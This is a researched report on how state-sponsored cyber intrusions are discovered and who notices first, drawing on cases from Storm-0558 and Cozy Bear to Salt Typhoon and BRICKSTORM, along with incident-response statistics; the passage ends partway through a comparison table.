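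Warning individuals was harder still. Microsoft sent them text messages, emails and pop-up notices from early July, but some recipients mistook these for spam. Bacon received an email telling him to change his password and thought it looked fraudulent. He changed the password without using the link, but learned of the break-in only when the FBI contacted him a month later. A new password would not have kept out someone who could forge tokens, but Microsoft had already cancelled the key used to forge them.

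The FBI could not simply take over notifying victims, because law and contracts limited what Microsoft could reveal about its customers without their consent. The FBI received a list of affected accounts on 10 July and had identified nearly all the owners by 25 July, almost six weeks after the first alert. When it heard that victims were ignoring Microsoft's messages, it arranged for officials to notify every identified owner. The Board recommended a distinctive phone alert for serious cases, similar to missing-child alerts, and said cloud providers should check that victims have received their warnings.

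### What Microsoft could establish about the theft of the key

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the hackers got the key. They ranged from an insider taking the key when Microsoft created it to an adversary breaking the cryptography with a quantum computer. Nine months later, Microsoft was still investigating.

In September 2023 Microsoft published an inaccurate explanation of how Storm-0558 had obtained the key. It wrote that a crash in April 2021 had left the key in a crash dump, a snapshot of a program's memory saved for engineers to study. According to Microsoft, staff then moved the dump to a less protected network, and Storm-0558 probably took it from there through an engineer's account. But Microsoft had never found a crash dump containing the key. It realised its mistake soon after publication and told the Board in November, but corrected the explanation publicly only on 12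 March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board.

There is better evidence that Storm-0558 was in Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021. It got in through an engineer whose device it had apparently compromised before Microsoft bought the engineer's employer, Affirmed Networks. Microsoft still thinks the most likely explanation is that an internal error exposed the key and the hackers found it using this engineer's account. It has no direct evidence of this, partly because it no longer has logs from that time. If Microsoft is right, the hackers had the key for almost two years before anyone noticed.

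Microsoft learned that its signing key had been stolen only because the hackers had to use it on Microsoft's service. Someone who stole model weights would not have to use them on the developer's service.

The Board recommended that cloud providers log all access to their most important keys, check those logs continuously, and keep them for at least two years after a key expires. With such records, Microsoft might have discovered the theft of the key as well as its consequences.

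### The log that cost extra

The State Department had the MailItemsAccessed log because it paid for Microsoft's G5 licence, a more expensive package for government agencies. Few if any of the other victims had bought the same logging. Microsoft charged extra for the only known log that could show customers that intruders were stealing their email through a flaw in Microsoft's own service.

On 19 July 2023, eight days after Microsoft first announced the intrusion, CISA (2023) said that many of the company's customers would get expanded logs at no extra charge. According to SC Media, from September customers with standard licences would gain more than 30 types of log that had been reserved for those who paid more, and Microsoft would keep logs for 180 days by default, twice as long as before. In 2024 CISA announced an expansion for federal agencies that included the log the State Department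 had used.

Free logs would have let Commerce reconstruct what happened to it, but they might not have helped it detect the hackers. The Board heard that few organisations analysed MailItemsAccessed in detail because it produces so much data, and that smaller ones would struggle to do so. The State Department had based its rules on three years of experience with unusual access to its mailboxes. In January 2025 CISA published a playbook to help organisations use the expanded logs, which should spread some of that skill, but someone still has to decide to investigate when an alert looks like another false alarm.

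### The intrusion that Microsoft found in its own email

Microsoft itself detected the next major intrusion into its systems on 12 January 2024, when its security team found hackers in the company's corporate email. Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard. The US and British governments say it is part of the SVR, the Russian intelligence service that Washington blames for the SolarWinds hack.

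Microsoft (2024) disclosed on 19 January that the hacking group Midnight Blizzard had been in its systems since late November 2023. The hackers tried common passwords on a small number of accounts until one worked on an old test account that did not require a second sign-in step. They then took over a test application with far-reaching permissions and used it to give themselves access to mailboxes. They read the email of senior leaders and of cybersecurity and legal staff, looking at first for information about Midnight Blizzard itself, and could have learned from the security team's email whether the team had noticed them.

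In guidance for other defenders, Microsoft (2024) said its investigators found the hackers by reviewing Exchange activity logs and combining them with what they already knew about the group. It did not say what prompted the review. Searching for known malicious IP addresses would not have worked, because the hackers routed their traffic through constantly changing home internet connections. Microsoft removed the hackers from the email accounts on or about 13 January, according to a securities filing quoted by TechTarget (2024).

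In both cases, an organisation found the hackers in records of its own email. This time Microsoft was the victim, and it knew how its mailboxes were normally used. It had also researched the attackers for years and could name them publicly within a week of finding them. Even so, it took about seven weeks to notice them, much longer than the State Department seems to have needed.

Microsoft's customers were now in a worse position than the State Department had been in 2023. Some had emailed passwords and other secrets to Microsoft, and the hackers had copied those emails from Microsoft's mailboxes, whose access logs no customer could see. In January Microsoft said it had no evidence that the hackers had reached customers' systems or its own source code. On 8 March Microsoft (2024) reported that the hackers had accessed some of its source code and internal systems, and were trying to use the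 secrets from the emails. It was contacting the affected customers as it found those secrets.

The hackers used a stolen credential to enter a Department of Veterans Affairs test environment around January, probably to see whether it worked, and stayed for one second. Microsoft told the department in March (Gorrivan, Tarabay and Gorelick, 2024, *Government says Veterans Affairs and State Departments were swept up*). The department could in principle have found the login in its own records, but a single valid sign-in that short is very weak evidence of an intrusion.

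CISA's emergency directive *ED 24-02* (2024) ordered the affected federal agencies to work out what the hackers had read and to reset any exposed credentials by 30 April. Microsoft and CISA had by then notified every agency whose stolen correspondence they had identified. In late June, more than five months after discovering the intrusion, Microsoft was still telling other customers which of their emails the hackers had taken, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Tells Some Clients That Russian Hackers Viewed Emails* (2024).

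## When have governments known before the victim did?

Microsoft and the State Department both found hackers in records of their own email. An intelligence service that is watching the hackers may learn of a theft while the victim still sees nothing unusual. The best-documented example comes from the Netherlands and involves the Russian group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard and many others call Cozy Bear.

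### The Dutch inside Cozy Bear's network

In the summer of 2014, a hacker from the AIVD, the Dutch intelligence and security service, broke into the network of a university building next to Red Square in Moscow. The hacking group Cozy Bear worked there, usually about ten people at a time, according to de Volkskrant's *Dutch agencies provide crucial intel about Russia's interference in US-elections*. The Dutch could follow what the group did on its computers. They also got into the security camera outside its room, photographed everyone who came and went, and compared the faces with those of known Russian spies. The AIVD concluded from this that the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, led the group.

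That November the Dutch watched the group prepare an attack on the US State Department. The Russians had already collected the email addresses and passwords of several officials, and they got into the department's unclassified network. The AIVD and its military counterpart told the NSA's liaison officer at the American embassy in The Hague, who alerted the agencies in Washington.

For the next 24 hours the Russians kept trying to reach the malware they had left in the department, and the Americans kept cutting off the servers that controlled it. The Dutch supplied the locations of those servers over a direct line that the NSA had opened for the purpose. The Russians still used their access to send a fake State Department email to someone at the White House, who typed his password into the page it linked to. That let them into White House email, and the Dutch reported this too.

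This is about as well as such detection can work. The Dutch knew who the attacker and the victim were, and passed on the warning almost at once. The State Department was also unusually easy to warn because it belongs to the government that received the tip, so nobody had to decide how much secret intelligence to share with a private company.

De Volkskrant's account relies on six anonymous American and Dutch sources. The AIVD declined to comment, and the Dutch interior minister would not discuss the story, AP reported. But American officials had told the Washington Post that a Western ally had hacked the Russians' computers and cameras and alerted the NSA, according to The Independent. Richard Ledgett, the NSA's deputy director, also said publicly in 2017 that the agency could see the attackers changing their methods during the fight. The story is therefore probably right in outline, though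 some of the same officials may have spoken to both newspapers.

The Dutch had this access for between one and two and a half years, so they had lost it by early 2017 and could not use it to watch the SVR hackers who broke into SolarWinds in January 2019. De Volkskrant notes that even a new firewall can end this kind of access. The Dutch were angry that American officials had told reporters about the "western ally", and became more cautious about what they shared.

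### Seven months of warnings to the Democratic National Committee

In 2015 the Dutch intelligence service AIVD watched Cozy Bear attack the Democratic National Committee (DNC). The FBI first called the DNC that September, but it is not clear whether the Dutch had prompted the call.

The agent's call went through the main switchboard and the help desk to Yared Tamene, a contractor who ran the DNC's IT. In the House Intelligence Committee's *Interview of Yared Tamene Wolde-Yohannes* (2017), Tamene said under oath that the agent asked him to look for web traffic to an address with a particular ending, but did not say when the traffic had occurred or which machines had sent or received it. The agent called the suspected intruders "the Dukes", another name for Cozy Bear. Tamene's team found one article about the Dukes, searched the network for the traces it described, and found none. He rated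 his concern at four or five out of ten.

The agent called or texted about once a month after that. Tamene understood that other intelligence agencies were giving the agent information that was already three weeks to a month old. The FBI had asked him to investigate quietly in case the intruders were reading the DNC's email, so he briefed his supervisor only in person or by phone.

In February 2016 the agent met Tamene and gave him four or five stapled strips of paper. Each gave, in a line or two, the date and time of suspicious traffic in December, with the web and network addresses blacked out. Tamene said the times were a great help, but his team searched the logs from November to January and found no match. He had begun to worry that the DNC's firewall was not recording the right things. The DNC got a new firewall in February and switched it on in March, but it could not show earlier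 traffic.

The FBI then sent details of some fraudulent emails, which were specific enough for the DNC to confirm that most of the addresses were real and that its spam filter had blocked nearly all the messages. In April the FBI asked for the email server's logs, about 15 gigabytes of data. Collecting them and getting the lawyers' approval took around ten days.

On 28 April, the day before the logs went to the FBI, Tamene's team noticed someone on a DNC server opening the password stores of several users. The intruders turned out to be from Fancy Bear, a Russian military intelligence group that the FBI's warnings had not covered. The DNC hired the security firm CrowdStrike, whose tools also found Cozy Bear within a few days.

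The FBI notified the DNC of the hackers' activity roughly a month after other agencies had seen it, and the DNC then took more than seven months to find the hackers.

Accounts differ on who was to blame for the second part. Tamene testified that he redoubled his efforts after every call. But according to a New York Times report quoted in emptywheel's *The DNC's Evolving Story about When They Knew They Were Targeted* (2016), a memo he wrote suggested that he did not look very hard, partly because he wasn't sure the caller was really from the FBI. The Daily Beast's *FBI Delayed Warning DNC of Russian Hacks* (2016) relays what sources told Reuters, that the FBI did not disclose its suspicion of the Russian government when it first contacted the party. Tamene recalled that the agent first mentioned Russians in November 2015, without saying that they worked for the state.

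The House Intelligence Committee found that victims did not always understand the FBI's warnings, even when these were reasonably clear, according to its report in a collection published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2019). The committee also thought the FBI's leaders should have contacted the DNC's leaders. The Senate's inquiry found that the FBI had no formal process for escalating a warning within the organisation it was alerting, according to CyberScoop's *Final Senate Intel report details remarkable contact between Trump campaign, Russian spies*. The DNC was also wary of the FBI, which was investigating Hillary Clinton's email servers at the time.

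Fuller information might not have been enough for the DNC to find the intrusion. With the web address and the times, it could have searched for the exact traffic the intelligence agencies had seen, but the search would have failed if the old firewall had not recorded that traffic. CrowdStrike had better tools and needed only days to find the intrusion. The FBI could probably have helped most by persuading someone senior at the DNC to hire a firm like CrowdStrike in September 2015.

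Few people in the government knew about the DNC intrusion either. Most of the senior officials interviewed for the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* first learned of it from the news, including Susan Rice, the national security adviser, and Lisa Monaco, the homeland security adviser. Both heard of it in June 2016, when the Washington Post published a story that the DNC had brought to the paper. Officials at first thought the intrusion was ordinary espionage. On 22 July WikiLeaks published about 20,000 of the DNC's emails.

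The government seems to have told most of Fancy Bear's individual targets even less than it told the DNC. Reporters interviewed nearly 80 Americans whom the group had targeted and found only two whom the FBI had warned, according to a press report quoted in EPIC's *FOIA Cases*. Under FBI procedures, agents were supposed to consider notifying a victim even when doing so might interfere with an investigation or intelligence operation. Some of these people may have received a fraudulent email without falling for it, so they may not all have been victims. But the intelligence agencies evidently knew of many more targets than the FBI warned.

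### The NSA's warning to Japan

In autumn 2020 the NSA discovered that Chinese military hackers had broken into Japan's defence networks, and it told the Japanese government, Arab News reported, citing an American newspaper. Paul Nakasone, the NSA's director, and Matthew Pottinger, the deputy national security adviser, flew to Tokyo to brief the defence minister, who put them in touch with the prime minister, according to CPO Magazine. Pottinger left the White House in January 2021, so Japan heard within a few months of the discovery.

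The source and importance of the warning must have been clear to Tokyo. Japan strengthened its networks, but in 2023 US officials still said that they were not secure enough and that this could limit American intelligence sharing. Most of the public information comes from current and former American officials, one of whom called the intrusion "shockingly bad". Japanese ministers said in August 2023 that they had not confirmed any leak of secret information.

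The NSA has not explained how it found the hackers. It may have been watching them directly, or seen Japanese data passing through a server it was already monitoring. An intelligence service can also come across another country's hackers because it has broken into the same machine, and that may have happened here.

### How hacking tools find rivals on the same machine

State hackers often check whether anyone else has already broken into a computer, mainly to protect themselves. A careless rival may set off an alarm and bring in investigators, who then find everyone on the machine. A skilled rival may record what they do or copy their tools. Allied services also try to avoid getting in each other's way, which soldiers call deconfliction.

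*King of the hill* (Guerrero-Saade, 2019) describes two systems for doing this, both made public by leaks. The first, a set of scripts known as Territorial Dispute, belonged to the Equation Group, a team of hackers that former NSA employees have tied to the agency. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the scripts along with many of the team's other tools.

The scripts work like a simple antivirus program, searching an infected computer for traces, such as file names, that the Equation Group had learned to associate with other hackers. Each numbered signature stands for one set of hackers. The CrySyS Lab in Hungary, whose researcher Boldizsár Bencsáth first drew attention to the scripts, matched several signatures to groups that security companies already knew.

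A separate list contained more than 5,000 names of drivers and other files, with advice on each. Some entries identified "friendly tools". Most carried the instruction "UNKNOWN – PLEASE PULL BACK", meaning the operator should leave the computer alone. Some of the unknown files turned out to be ordinary programs for burning CDs.

The second system, revealed in documents leaked by Edward Snowden, belonged to Canada's signals intelligence agency. Software on an infected machine gathered information about that machine and sent it to the agency. A program called REPLICANT FARM then compared the information with what the agency knew about each hacking group. This kept most of the analysis and the list of known groups off the target's computer, where someone might find them.

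Both methods work best against hackers whom the agency already knows. A new group with new tools may go unnoticed, and malicious files often have the same names as normal ones, which causes false alarms. The Equation Group did not recognise even all friendly tools. Its list marked older tools from a set that researchers call the Lamberts as friendly, but a later one as unknown.

An agency that finds a rival on a computer it has broken into usually knows who the victim is, because it chose that computer. It also has a strong reason to keep quiet, since it would have to explain what it was doing there. And it can look only on machines it has broken into, which will mostly belong to its own intelligence targets. The method is therefore better suited to learning about foreign hackers than to protecting a company at home.

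Computers infected by several hackers can also help private researchers. Researchers called one such computer the "Magnet of Threats" because so many hackers had infected it. Kaspersky, a Moscow security company, found a single driver on it, searched for that driver elsewhere, and uncovered more than a decade of the Equation Group's operations.

### What Israel saw inside Kaspersky's network

Israeli intelligence broke into Kaspersky's network in an operation that the company later named Duqu 2.0. According to a New York Times report quoted in Schneier's *More on Kaspersky and the Stolen NSA Attack Tools*, the Israelis found Russian government hackers using Kaspersky's access to its customers' computers to search for secret American programs. The Israelis sent the NSA screenshots and other evidence.

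Antivirus software is useful for spying because it must be able to read nearly every file on a computer and can send suspicious ones to its maker for analysis. In this case the files included NSA hacking tools on the home computer of someone who worked for the agency. The NSA, the victim, learned of the theft from an ally that was spying on the antivirus maker.

Kaspersky agreed that its software had collected NSA files but gave a more innocent explanation. In an internal investigation, Kaspersky (2017) searched its records from June 2014 onwards for alerts about Equation Group tools. It concluded that its product had detected malicious software on the machine, as it was supposed to, and had sent an archive back for analysis. The company said its chief executive ordered the files deleted after an analyst saw that the archive contained source code for the tools.

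Kaspersky denied a Wall Street Journal report that its programs had searched for terms such as "top secret", and said it had found no sign that anyone except the Israelis had hacked it, Fortune (2017) reported. The company also found that the same home computer had been infected with a backdoor, so other hackers could have taken the files without its help.

Even the date of the theft is disputed. The Journal put it in 2015, but Kaspersky thought it happened between 11 September and 17 November 2014, according to SecurityWeek.

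The Israeli screenshots could settle much of this, but they are not public. Kaspersky had a commercial reason to deny that Russian intelligence was using its products, though it may have believed its denial. It noticed the Israelis only in 2015, so its failure to find Russian hackers does not prove that there were none. The date on which Israel told the NSA is not public either, so outsiders cannot calculate the delay. To warn the Americans, Israel had to reveal its access to Kaspersky's network, which is a good reason for a spy agency to hesitate before warning even a close ally.

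### Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon

It is harder to say who first discovered two large Chinese campaigns. One was by Salt Typhoon, an espionage group that got into at least nine American telecommunications companies. The FBI later warned hundreds of organisations about the group. In January 2025 Jen Easterly, CISA's director, said her agency's threat hunters had seen Salt Typhoon on federal networks before anyone discovered it at the telecoms companies (CyberScoop, *CISA director says threat hunters spotted Salt Typhoon on federal networks*).

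According to Cybersecurity Dive, Easterly said this work allowed law enforcement to seek legal process for the hackers' rented servers. Information from those servers then led investigators to the wider campaign. If she is right, CISA noticed the first sign of the campaign before recognising that it was part of something larger. The sequence also fits American law, because CISA's findings in the government's own logs gave investigators grounds to look at privately owned servers.

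Easterly was about to leave office and had an interest in showing that her agency worked. CISA has not published the date of the sighting, so there is no way to tell how long the telecoms companies waited for a warning. US officials said the campaign had been under way for up to two years and had gone undetected for months, so the agencies missed it during that time as well as the companies.

In her account, the government was also a victim. Like the State Department in 2023, it found the hackers by looking at its own systems, which was possible only because they had broken into government networks as well as those of the telecoms companies. Nothing in her account suggests that American spies had been watching the hackers.

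T-Mobile also caught part of the campaign. It said in November 2024 that it had noticed and stopped hackers trying to reach its systems through another telecoms company's network. This does not contradict Easterly, since the government and T-Mobile could have seen different attempts at different times.

Differences in naming also make it harder to say who was first. CISA (2025) and its partners issued an advisory on Chinese hackers whose activity overlaps with what companies call Salt Typhoon, OPERATOR PANDA and RedMike, among other names. Each name covers the intrusions that one company has grouped together, so a company may have tracked some of the same hackers for years without knowing they were in American telephone networks.

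Some companies probably got their first useful warning from the news. Michael Machtinger, an FBI official, said the companies that worked with the FBI and CISA soon after the campaign became public had been the most successful in limiting the damage, according to CyberScoop. But he was promoting cooperation with the FBI, and the companies that responded quickly may already have had better security.

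Volt Typhoon, another Chinese group, broke into power, water, transport and communications networks. US agencies believe it wanted to be able to disrupt them in a conflict. Microsoft and the agencies disclosed the intrusions on the same day, 24 May 2023, so the disclosures don't show who found them first. The New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies had noticed the intrusions that February, around the time the US shot down a Chinese balloon. Microsoft told the newspaper that its own analysts had found the group while investigating an intrusion at an American port, and then in other networks, including some in Guam.

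Both claims could be true. The Council on Foreign Relations article points out that the government's constant requests for more information from security firms suggest those firms have a lot that it lacks. Neither side was especially quick in this case. Microsoft thought the group had been active since mid-2021, and in February 2024 the agencies said it had been in some networks for at least five years.

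Some victims first learned of Volt Typhoon's intrusions from the government. Shortly before Thanksgiving in 2023, the FBI called the manager of a small public electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, to tell him the group was in its network, The Register reported in 2025. The security firm Dragos found that the hackers had been there for more than 300 days. The FBI had publicly identified the group six months before the call but may not have known about this victim until much later.

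### The Farewell documents

Some of the clearest cases of a government learning of a theft from the thief's side date from before computer intrusions were common. In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer in the Soviet KGB, began passing documents to the DST, France's domestic security service, which code-named him Farewell. His job was to evaluate the material brought in by the part of the KGB that stole Western science and technology.

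Gus Weiss, an American official who worked on the response, described the case in *The Farewell Dossier* (1996), published in the CIA's journal. Vetrov supplied about 4,000 documents listing what Soviet agencies had asked the KGB to steal, what it had obtained and which officers were working on it. The KGB had been taking Western designs for radar, computers, machine tools and semiconductors on a large scale since 1970, and had met roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the requests.

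Many of the thefts would have left little for a victim to notice. KGB officers recruited employees, bought equipment through front companies and joined visiting delegations. On one visit to Boeing, a Soviet guest put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. No single company could have seen the scale of the effort from its own losses, but the KGB had to keep a central list to know what it still needed.

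President François Mitterrand told Ronald Reagan about Vetrov in July 1981, and the CIA received the documents the following month. The Americans had good reason not to warn every company on the list, because suddenly tighter security around exactly the items the KGB wanted could have exposed Vetrov. Weiss also proposed exploiting the list by letting the KGB steal products that would appear to work and later fail. The CIA took up the idea, and some American companies helped prepare the faulty goods.

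Those companies had to know at least part of the story. There is no public record of when, or whether, the others learned that the KGB had stolen from them. By the time Western governments learned from Vetrov about thefts in the early 1970s, around ten years had already passed. When France expelled 47 Soviet officials in April 1983, Soviet authorities had already imprisoned Vetrov for a murder unrelated to his spying. They executed him after discovering that he had worked for the French.

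Vetrov gave the French more information than a victim's logs could have, because his documents covered many victims and what the KGB planned to steal next. But the French and Americans learned this only because one man chose to betray the KGB, and by then the thefts had gone on for more than a decade.

### The walk-in document on the W-88

In 1995 a walk-in, someone who volunteers information to an intelligence service, approached the CIA outside China and offered it Chinese government documents. One document, marked secret and dated 1988, contained design information about the W-88, the most modern nuclear warhead in the US arsenal, which submarines carry on Trident missiles. A House committee led by Christopher Cox disclosed this in a 1999 report.

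American scientists already had some grounds for suspicion because Chinese nuclear tests from 1992 onwards suggested that China was developing smaller warheads. But they could not tell from the tests whether China had stolen a design or developed its own. The document was much stronger evidence because it included details about the W-88 that China should not have had.

The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent the walk-in, but its analysts judged the American design information in the document to be genuine. Why China would reveal a successful theft has never been clear. It may have wanted the US to know how capable its weapons were becoming. Chinese intelligence may have been trying to place a double agent and needed something valuable to win the CIA's trust, or it may have handed over the document by mistake among less important ones. China denied stealing the design and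 said such information was publicly available.

These doubts matter to anyone who relies on intelligence from the attacker's side. Vetrov's documents harmed the KGB, so it probably did not mean the French to have them. In the W-88 case, China may have chosen when the US found out and how much it learned. The information was real, but the US could not safely assume it was complete.

The victim in this case was part of the US government, the Energy Department, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons. Its specialists studied the document in 1995, soon after the CIA obtained it. But China had had the information since at least 1988, and for seven years neither the laboratories nor American intelligence knew for certain that it had gotten out.

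Even then, the document did not show where the leak had occurred. Investigators concentrated on Los Alamos, which designed the W-88, and on Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there. The government charged him in 1999 with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear information and held him in solitary confinement for about nine months. It never charged him with spying. He pleaded guilty to a single count, and the judge apologised for how the government had treated him.

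Information about the warhead had also gone to hundreds of other recipients in the government, the armed forces and private contractors. In 1999 the FBI widened its search to include them. An official damage assessment that year concluded that China had obtained at least basic design information by espionage but could not determine whether China had any blueprints. The government has never publicly identified the person who gave China the W-88 information.

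## What do the wider record and the statistics show?

The cases described so far became famous partly because they were unusual. Companies that investigate intrusions see many more, most of which never make the news, and some publish figures on who noticed first. Most of these figures combine espionage with ordinary crime, but they are a useful check on the famous cases.

### Who noticed first in Mandiant's investigations

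The best-known figures come from *M-Trends 2026*, which Mandiant, now part of Google, based on more than 500,000 hours of work on intrusions in 2025. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 percent of cases. Outsiders notified them in 34 percent, and in the other 14 percent the attackers announced themselves, usually with a ransom note. The median dwell time, which is the time between intrusion and detection, was 14 days overall and 122 days for espionage.

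The shares of 52, 34 and 14 percent cover all kinds of intrusion. Mandiant reports a separate dwell time for espionage but does not report separately who detected espionage intrusions, so these shares do not show that victims find half of all state intrusions themselves.

Ransomware attackers often announce themselves and spies do not, so ransomware cases could skew the overall figures. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), a shorter edition, puts the share of ransomware cases in which the attackers announced themselves at 44 percent. The victim noticed in 41 percent and an outsider in 15 percent. Ransomware featured in 13 percent of all investigations. If both sets of figures refer to the same cases, subtracting the ransomware cases leaves victims first in about 54 percent of the rest and outsiders in about 37 percent, nearly the same as with ransomware included. But the rest still includes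 other kinds of extortion, bribed employees and North Koreans who get hired as remote IT workers under false names, and those cases cannot be subtracted using the published figures.

The outsiders Mandiant counts include law enforcement agencies, national computer emergency teams, security companies and business partners. Mandiant does not report how often each gave the warning. Even if governments had given all these warnings, they would have been the first to tell the victim in only about a third of cases. This upper limit could be higher for espionage alone.

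Intrusions that outsiders reported had a median dwell time of 25 days, compared with nine days for those that victims found. Victims who notice an intruder tend to do so early, which leaves outsiders with the intrusions that victims missed, so the longer dwell time does not mean that outsiders are slow.

In the summary *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant vice president Kutscher (2026) interprets the rise in the share of intrusions that victims discovered themselves, from 43 percent in 2024 to 52 percent in 2025, as a sign that organisations can see more of what happens on their networks. That may be so, but the share has fluctuated for years, from 6 percent in 2011 to 62 percent in 2017 and 37 percent in 2022. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, it jumped from 41 to 60 percent between 2024 and 2025. Defenders do not usually improve or decline that quickly, so much of the change more likely reflects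 a different mix of clients and attackers each year.

### Older figures for espionage alone

The telecoms company Verizon once published a breakdown of which outsiders warned victims, which Mandiant does not. Verizon's *2014 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2014) shows how 302 espionage cases were discovered in its data for 2013. Outsiders told the victim in 85 percent of them, including law enforcement in 16 percent and an unrelated party in 67 percent. The unrelated party was typically a research or threat intelligence organisation that had seen the victim's machines contacting a known hacking group's server.

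These figures suggest that security researchers warned about four times as many espionage victims as the police did. But they are old, and they depend heavily on who supplied the data. Verizon's count of espionage incidents more than tripled in a year, to 511, and it attributed the increase mainly to new contributors, including malware researchers and companies that respond to break-ins. Such contributors will know of many cases in which a researcher or security company warned the victim. The 16 percent credited to the police may also include tips that began with an intelligence service, since the FBI often passes on what other agencies have learned, as it did to the Democratic National Committee.

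Verizon's *2020–2021 Cyber-Espionage Report* (2020) covers seven years of data, in which the most common means of discovery were suspicious traffic (48 percent) and antivirus software (23 percent). Either a victim or an outsider can notice suspicious traffic, so these figures are less helpful than the older split.

The same publication has better information on delays, although Verizon knew the time to discovery for only 125 of its 1,580 espionage breaches. Of those 125, 30 percent took months to discover and another 39 percent took years. The median breach therefore took months to discover, which is consistent with Mandiant's 122 days for 2025, but the 125 may not be typical.

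### BRICKSTORM and the missing logs

Some espionage lasts far longer than four months. Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025), in *Another BRICKSTORM*, described a campaign in which suspected Chinese hackers went unnoticed for 393 days on average. Mandiant had been investigating these intrusions since March 2025, mostly at American law firms, technology companies and firms that provide software or services to other businesses. BRICKSTORM is the name of the hackers' backdoor. (The 393 days is an average, which a few very long cases can pull up, so it is not directly comparable with the median of 122.)

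The hackers put the backdoor on equipment that cannot run normal detection software, such as the devices that connect a company's network to the internet. Security teams often leave this equipment out of their inventories and central logs. From there the hackers moved to the systems that manage virtual machines, which are software-based computers that share physical hardware. In at least two cases they copied entire virtual machines, including ones that controlled sign-ins or stored passwords. They could read the files in a copy without switching it on, so the security software inside it never ran and could not raise an alarm.

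Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days to save money, according to Mandiant. If a company with such a policy discovers an intruder 393 days after the break-in, it no longer has logs of the break-in or the ten months that followed. A company that keeps logs for 360 days still loses the first month. Detection software often keeps its most detailed telemetry for only 7 to 30 days.

Victims in this position may never learn how the hackers got in or what they took. Because logs are missing, investigators can date a break-in only from the oldest trace they find, so some published dwell times are probably too short. Old backups can help. In several BRICKSTORM cases, investigators found the backdoor in a backup after the hackers had deleted it from the live system.

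BRICKSTORM also shows how hard it can be to credit one party with a discovery. The hackers used different server addresses for each victim, as in the SolarWinds campaign, but Mandiant knew of several customers who had found the backdoor by searching their own backups for distinctive patterns in its code. To do this, they had to know what the code looked like, and that knowledge generally comes from a vendor. Mandiant's statistics have no category for such joint discoveries.

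### Four discoveries by private companies

Google discovered Operation Aurora in its own network in December 2009. The following month it announced that hackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property and had also targeted at least twenty other large companies. The New York Times reported that Google's engineers had got into a server in Taiwan that the hackers were using, and found traces there of attacks on other companies. If so, a private company had obtained intelligence from the attackers' side, and it warned the government. In 2013 the Washington Post reported that the hackers had also reached a Google database with information on court-ordered surveillance. China could have learned from it which of its agents the Americans were watching.

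In January 2021 Volexity, the small firm that had suspected a bad SolarWinds update the previous summer, noticed two customers' email servers sending large amounts of data to unfamiliar addresses. The servers ran Microsoft Exchange, and hackers were exploiting flaws in it that Microsoft had not yet fixed. Volexity told Microsoft on 2 February. DEVCORE, a Taiwanese security company, had reported two of the flaws on 5 January, but it had found them through its own research rather than by seeing an attack.

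Microsoft released fixes for Exchange on 2 March and blamed the attacks on Hafnium, its name for a Chinese state group. The first known attacks dated from early January, so the security vendor Volexity had caught them within about a month. But hackers had begun breaking into Exchange servers in bulk before the fixes came out, and most victims got no warning in time. Krebs on Security soon reported at least 30,000 victims in the United States.

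The other two discoveries exposed operations reportedly run by Western or allied governments. Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, found it in June 2010 while investigating why an Iranian customer's computers kept restarting. Researchers at several other companies then took months to work out that it was meant for sabotage. By then it had been spreading for at least a year. Symantec, an American antivirus company, later discovered that someone had submitted an early version to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007, but nobody had recognised it. In 2012 the New York Times reported that the US and Israel had created Stuxnet, which neither government has confirmed.

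Kaspersky discovered Duqu 2.0 in its own network in the spring of 2015, while testing a new product for detecting this kind of intrusion. The malware ran almost entirely in memory and left little on disk. The intruders were reportedly the Israelis who had watched Russian hackers at work in Kaspersky's network. Kaspersky also found victims linked to the venues of international negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme.

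VirusBlokAda is Belarusian and Kaspersky is Russian. The governments behind these operations had no reason to announce them, and American security companies had more to lose by exposing them than Belarusian or Russian companies did.

### Recent discoveries by governments

In May 2025 several government agencies that respond to intrusions at government organisations asked Cisco to help investigate attacks on a type of Cisco firewall used by some of those organisations. Cisco found that the hackers had exploited flaws it had not known about, switched off logging and deliberately crashed devices to prevent analysis. Cisco linked the hackers to a state-sponsored campaign from the year before. The public learned of this on 25 September, when Cisco released fixes and CISA ordered federal agencies to check their firewalls.

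Also in May 2025, the Dutch intelligence services announced that they had identified a Russian hacking group they call Laundry Bear. They had come across it while investigating the September 2024 theft of police officers' contact details. Microsoft published its own findings on the group the same day, under the name Void Blizzard.

Governments deserve credit for both discoveries, but officials made them by investigating break-ins to government systems, which is also how the State Department found Storm-0558. Neither announcement suggests that a spy agency learned of the intrusions by monitoring the hackers themselves.

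Another way to see who notices attacks is to look at who reports zero-day flaws, which attackers exploit before a fix exists. Attackers now do this routinely. Kutscher estimates that in 2025 exploitation began on average seven days before the software maker released a fix. Software makers usually credit whoever reported a flaw, and Google's Project Zero team includes these names in its public list of zero-days. Many are researchers at security companies, or at Google and Microsoft. Government agencies are also credited, as in the Cisco case.

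The list probably understates what governments know, because some credits go to anonymous researchers, and an intelligence service that wants to hide its interest in a flaw can report it without taking credit or keep it for its own use. A credit also does not show who first noticed an attack, since researchers such as those at DEVCORE may find a flaw without knowing that anyone is exploiting it.

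### Fifteen campaigns compared

The table below lists fifteen well-documented cases, each a campaign or, where the public information concerns one victim, a single intrusion. It includes only cases that involved computers and that investigators or officials have linked to a state. The first criterion excludes the Farewell documents and the W-88.

The first sign is the earliest publicly known observation by anyone, even if that person misunderstood it. We credit recognition to the first party known to have understood that the activity was an intrusion of this kind. A government that found hackers in its own systems counts as a victim, and one that was watching the hackers counts as an intelligence service. The lag runs from the first known break-in to recognition, unless otherwise noted in the table.

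| Campaign | First sign | Recognition | Who told whom | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US State Department, 2014 | Dutch intelligence service, watching the hackers | The same | Dutch services told the NSA, which alerted Washington | Almost none |
| Operation Aurora, 2009 | Google, as victim | Google | Google told other victims and the US government | Not public |
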